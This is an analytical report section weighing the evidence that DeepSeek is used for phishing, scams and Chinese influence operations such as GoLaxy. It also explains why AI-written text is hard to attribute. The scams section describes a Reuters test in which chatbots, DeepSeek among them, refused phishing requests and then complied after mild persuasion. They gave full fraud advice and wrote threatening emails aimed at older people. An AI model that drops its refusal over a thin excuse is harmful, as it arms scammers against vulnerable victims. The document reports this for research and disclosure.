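Security firms and AI companies have published far less about the use of DeepSeek for fraud and propaganda than about its use for hacking. Most of the reports on fraud and propaganda show only that somebody was interested in DeepSeek, or that a tester could get it to write something harmful. The strongest evidence of real use concerns Chinese influence operations (covert, coordinated efforts to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts), but it is unclear how much DeepSeek contributed to them.

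### Phishing by Chinese-speaking hackers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a group of banned Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts. The users developed malware and wrote phishing emails. They were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought this was consistent with hacking for Chinese intelligence.

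The same users looked into automating more of their work with DeepSeek. They seemed to be exploring a mass phishing system that would find targets online and write content likely to interest each of them. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if they did, which model they used.

A group that was already phishing people considered using DeepSeek to do more of it, but the phishing emails OpenAI saw were generated with ChatGPT.

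A case from June 2026 comes closer to showing use. The security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attack scripts, the operators' logs and victims' source code. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro for tasks that included reworking attack code and creating phishing pages. They targeted government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and financial companies in Europe, Asia and Australia. But SC Media doesn't specify which model did which task, so Claude may have made the phishing pages. It also doesn't report that anyone fell for them. The attackers got into the Thai government's system through a software flaw.

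### Chinese influence operations

In 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT for help with status reports on covert operations against the government's opponents at home and abroad. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province, and the whole effort involved thousands of fake accounts on dozens of platforms. According to OpenAI, the operators also ran AI models locally, including DeepSeek and Qwen, for tasks ranging from writing content to monitoring and profiling their targets.

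This is better evidence than the phishing group's questions, because the user was apparently describing work already under way. But officials have reasons to make their projects sound advanced, and OpenAI could not observe the local models. A list of models also can't show how much of the propaganda, if any, DeepSeek wrote.

If the description is accurate, the open weights mattered to these operators, as they did not to the attacker in Zhuhai.

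The best-known documents on Chinese AI propaganda come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson revealed the leak in August 2025, and the university has published the papers as *The GoLaxy Documents*. They run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy uses them to promote a "Smart Propaganda System" that is supposed to follow public debates, profile individuals and produce messages to influence them.

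The leaked GoLaxy papers are weak evidence about DeepSeek. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that GoLaxy's public platform had begun using DeepSeek, but attributed this to the company's website rather than the leaked papers. Most of the papers are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed.

Goldstein told an audience at DEF CON, a hacking conference, that "some of the documents refer to the company using DeepSeek in this", Thomson reported in The Register. He may have meant later or undated documents. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* then attributed to him the firmer claim that GoLaxy uses systems like DeepSeek to create fake profiles and push narratives favourable to Beijing.

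GoLaxy denied that it was creating a bot network or had done any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It called the Times's information "misinformation". After the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing from its website references to its national security work for the Chinese government.

The papers describe campaigns by GoLaxy. In 2020, the company identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts in connection with Hong Kong's new national security law and spread messages that played down opposition to it. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policy. In December 2023, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions in Taiwan before an election. The Times could not tell from the papers whether GoLaxy had used its propaganda system to write or spread messages automatically. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has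 arrived* (2025) says that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

DeepSeek was founded in 2023, too late to have helped with the Hong Kong campaign. R1 came out more than a year after GoLaxy's advice on Taiwan. If GoLaxy has used R1 for propaganda, it did so in later work.

GoLaxy is part of a large industry of Chinese companies that monitor public opinion for government offices, universities, courts and hospitals, and often help them steer it (Ohlberg, 2026, *Outsourcing Influence*). Several of these companies, including GoLaxy, claim that DeepSeek has made their monitoring more effective. Some have built R1 into their products or used it as the basis for their own models. Ohlberg thinks language models could be especially useful for operations abroad, because the industry is short of people who speak foreign languages well.

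These companies probably use DeepSeek, since it is a cheap Chinese model that anyone may build on and they would have little reason to invent the connection. It is less certain that it works as well as they claim, because they are trying to sell their products. Monitoring what people post is different from running fake accounts, although it can help operators choose whom to target. Ohlberg wrote that, as of April 2026, the fake accounts identified in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Most systems in the industry still depended on human operators.

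### Scams

The most detailed evidence about DeepSeek and ordinary fraud comes from a test by journalists. Reuters (2025) asked DeepSeek and five other chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans. The chatbots mostly refused when the reporters made the purpose obvious, but all six complied after mild persuasion or a simple excuse.

DeepSeek, like ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI, gave detailed advice on running a fraud from start to finish. It suggested a way to keep victims from realising too soon that they had lost their money. All four wrote fake tax demands and text messages that appeared to come from banks. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard who worked with Reuters, got DeepSeek to write an email threatening people with the loss of their Social Security benefits unless they paid $499. In its displayed reasoning, DeepSeek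 first refused and then agreed to write the email.

Reuters and Heiding then tested nine of the emails on 108 older volunteers recruited through two seniors' organisations in California. The reporters had created several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Five of the chatbots had written these nine (Heiding left out Gemini because there were few volunteers). About 11% of the volunteers clicked.

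None of the recipients clicked on an email written by DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Of the five emails that got clicks, Meta AI wrote two, Grok two and Claude one. At least one of the other four was ChatGPT's, so DeepSeek wrote at most three. That is far too few to conclude that DeepSeek is bad at phishing, and Reuters says it didn't design the study to compare chatbots.

Reuters' evidence from real scam operations was about ChatGPT. Three people who were forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia said they had routinely used it to translate messages and answer victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, called ChatGPT "the most-used AI tool to help scammers do their thing". But he left in April 2025 after about four months, so he would have seen little of any later move to DeepSeek. OpenAI also described scam networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT.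 This is weak evidence about DeepSeek's share of scammers' AI use, because OpenAI was looking at its own customers.

Some scammers have probably used DeepSeek. It is cheap and writes well enough for scams, and in early 2025 criminals on forums that Check Point watched were discussing using it for spam and bank fraud. But neither Check Point nor Reuters identified anyone who had lost money to a scam written with DeepSeek.

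### The EU presentation on phishing

In August 2026, *The EU cannot send a classified file to itself securely* (Constantin, 2026) described an internal EU presentation about state-sponsored phishing attacks aimed at taking over senior officials' messaging accounts. The article also covered TeamT5's claims that Chinese state hackers use DeepSeek. Constantin described these claims as a separate report from the same week, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that hackers had used DeepSeek against the officials.

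Politico first reported on a presentation by the EU's Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board. Euronews' *State actors tried to hack EU officials' messaging apps, cybersecurity body warns* (2026), based on a copy Euronews obtained, reports that attackers tried to take over Signal and WhatsApp accounts and sent personalised messages that referred to EU topics such as sanctions. The article doesn't name the states responsible or mention any AI model. A person or a language model could have written the messages, and the coverage gives no reason to connect them with DeepSeek.

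### Why text is harder to attribute than an intrusion

A scam email or propaganda post normally carries no record of the model used to write it, because someone copies the text out of a chatbot and sends only that. Agent frameworks usually do record the model, which is how Unit 42 could count the Cairn operations that ran on DeepSeek's models.

Investigators can look for a model's stylistic habits, but scam messages are often short, and senders can edit them. One of the Cambodian networks told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Operators can also have a second model translate or rewrite the first one's output. Ohlberg says some companies have built their own models on R1, and text from those models may resemble DeepSeek's.

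Even a good detector would wrongly flag many emails if DeepSeek wrote only a small share of them. Suppose DeepSeek wrote 20 out of 1,000 scam emails, and a detector correctly classified 95% of DeepSeek's emails and 95% of the rest. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980, so only about 28% of the flagged emails would be DeepSeek's.

The company that runs a hosted model can better identify text its model wrote, because it can compare suspicious text with its own records. OpenAI could tell from its records that the operators of Stop News, a Russian influence operation, had used ChatGPT to write video scripts and an OpenAI model to make an image they posted on X. But it couldn't tell which company's model had produced the AI newsreader in the videos. DeepSeek could search its logs in the same way, but only for text generated through its hosted service.
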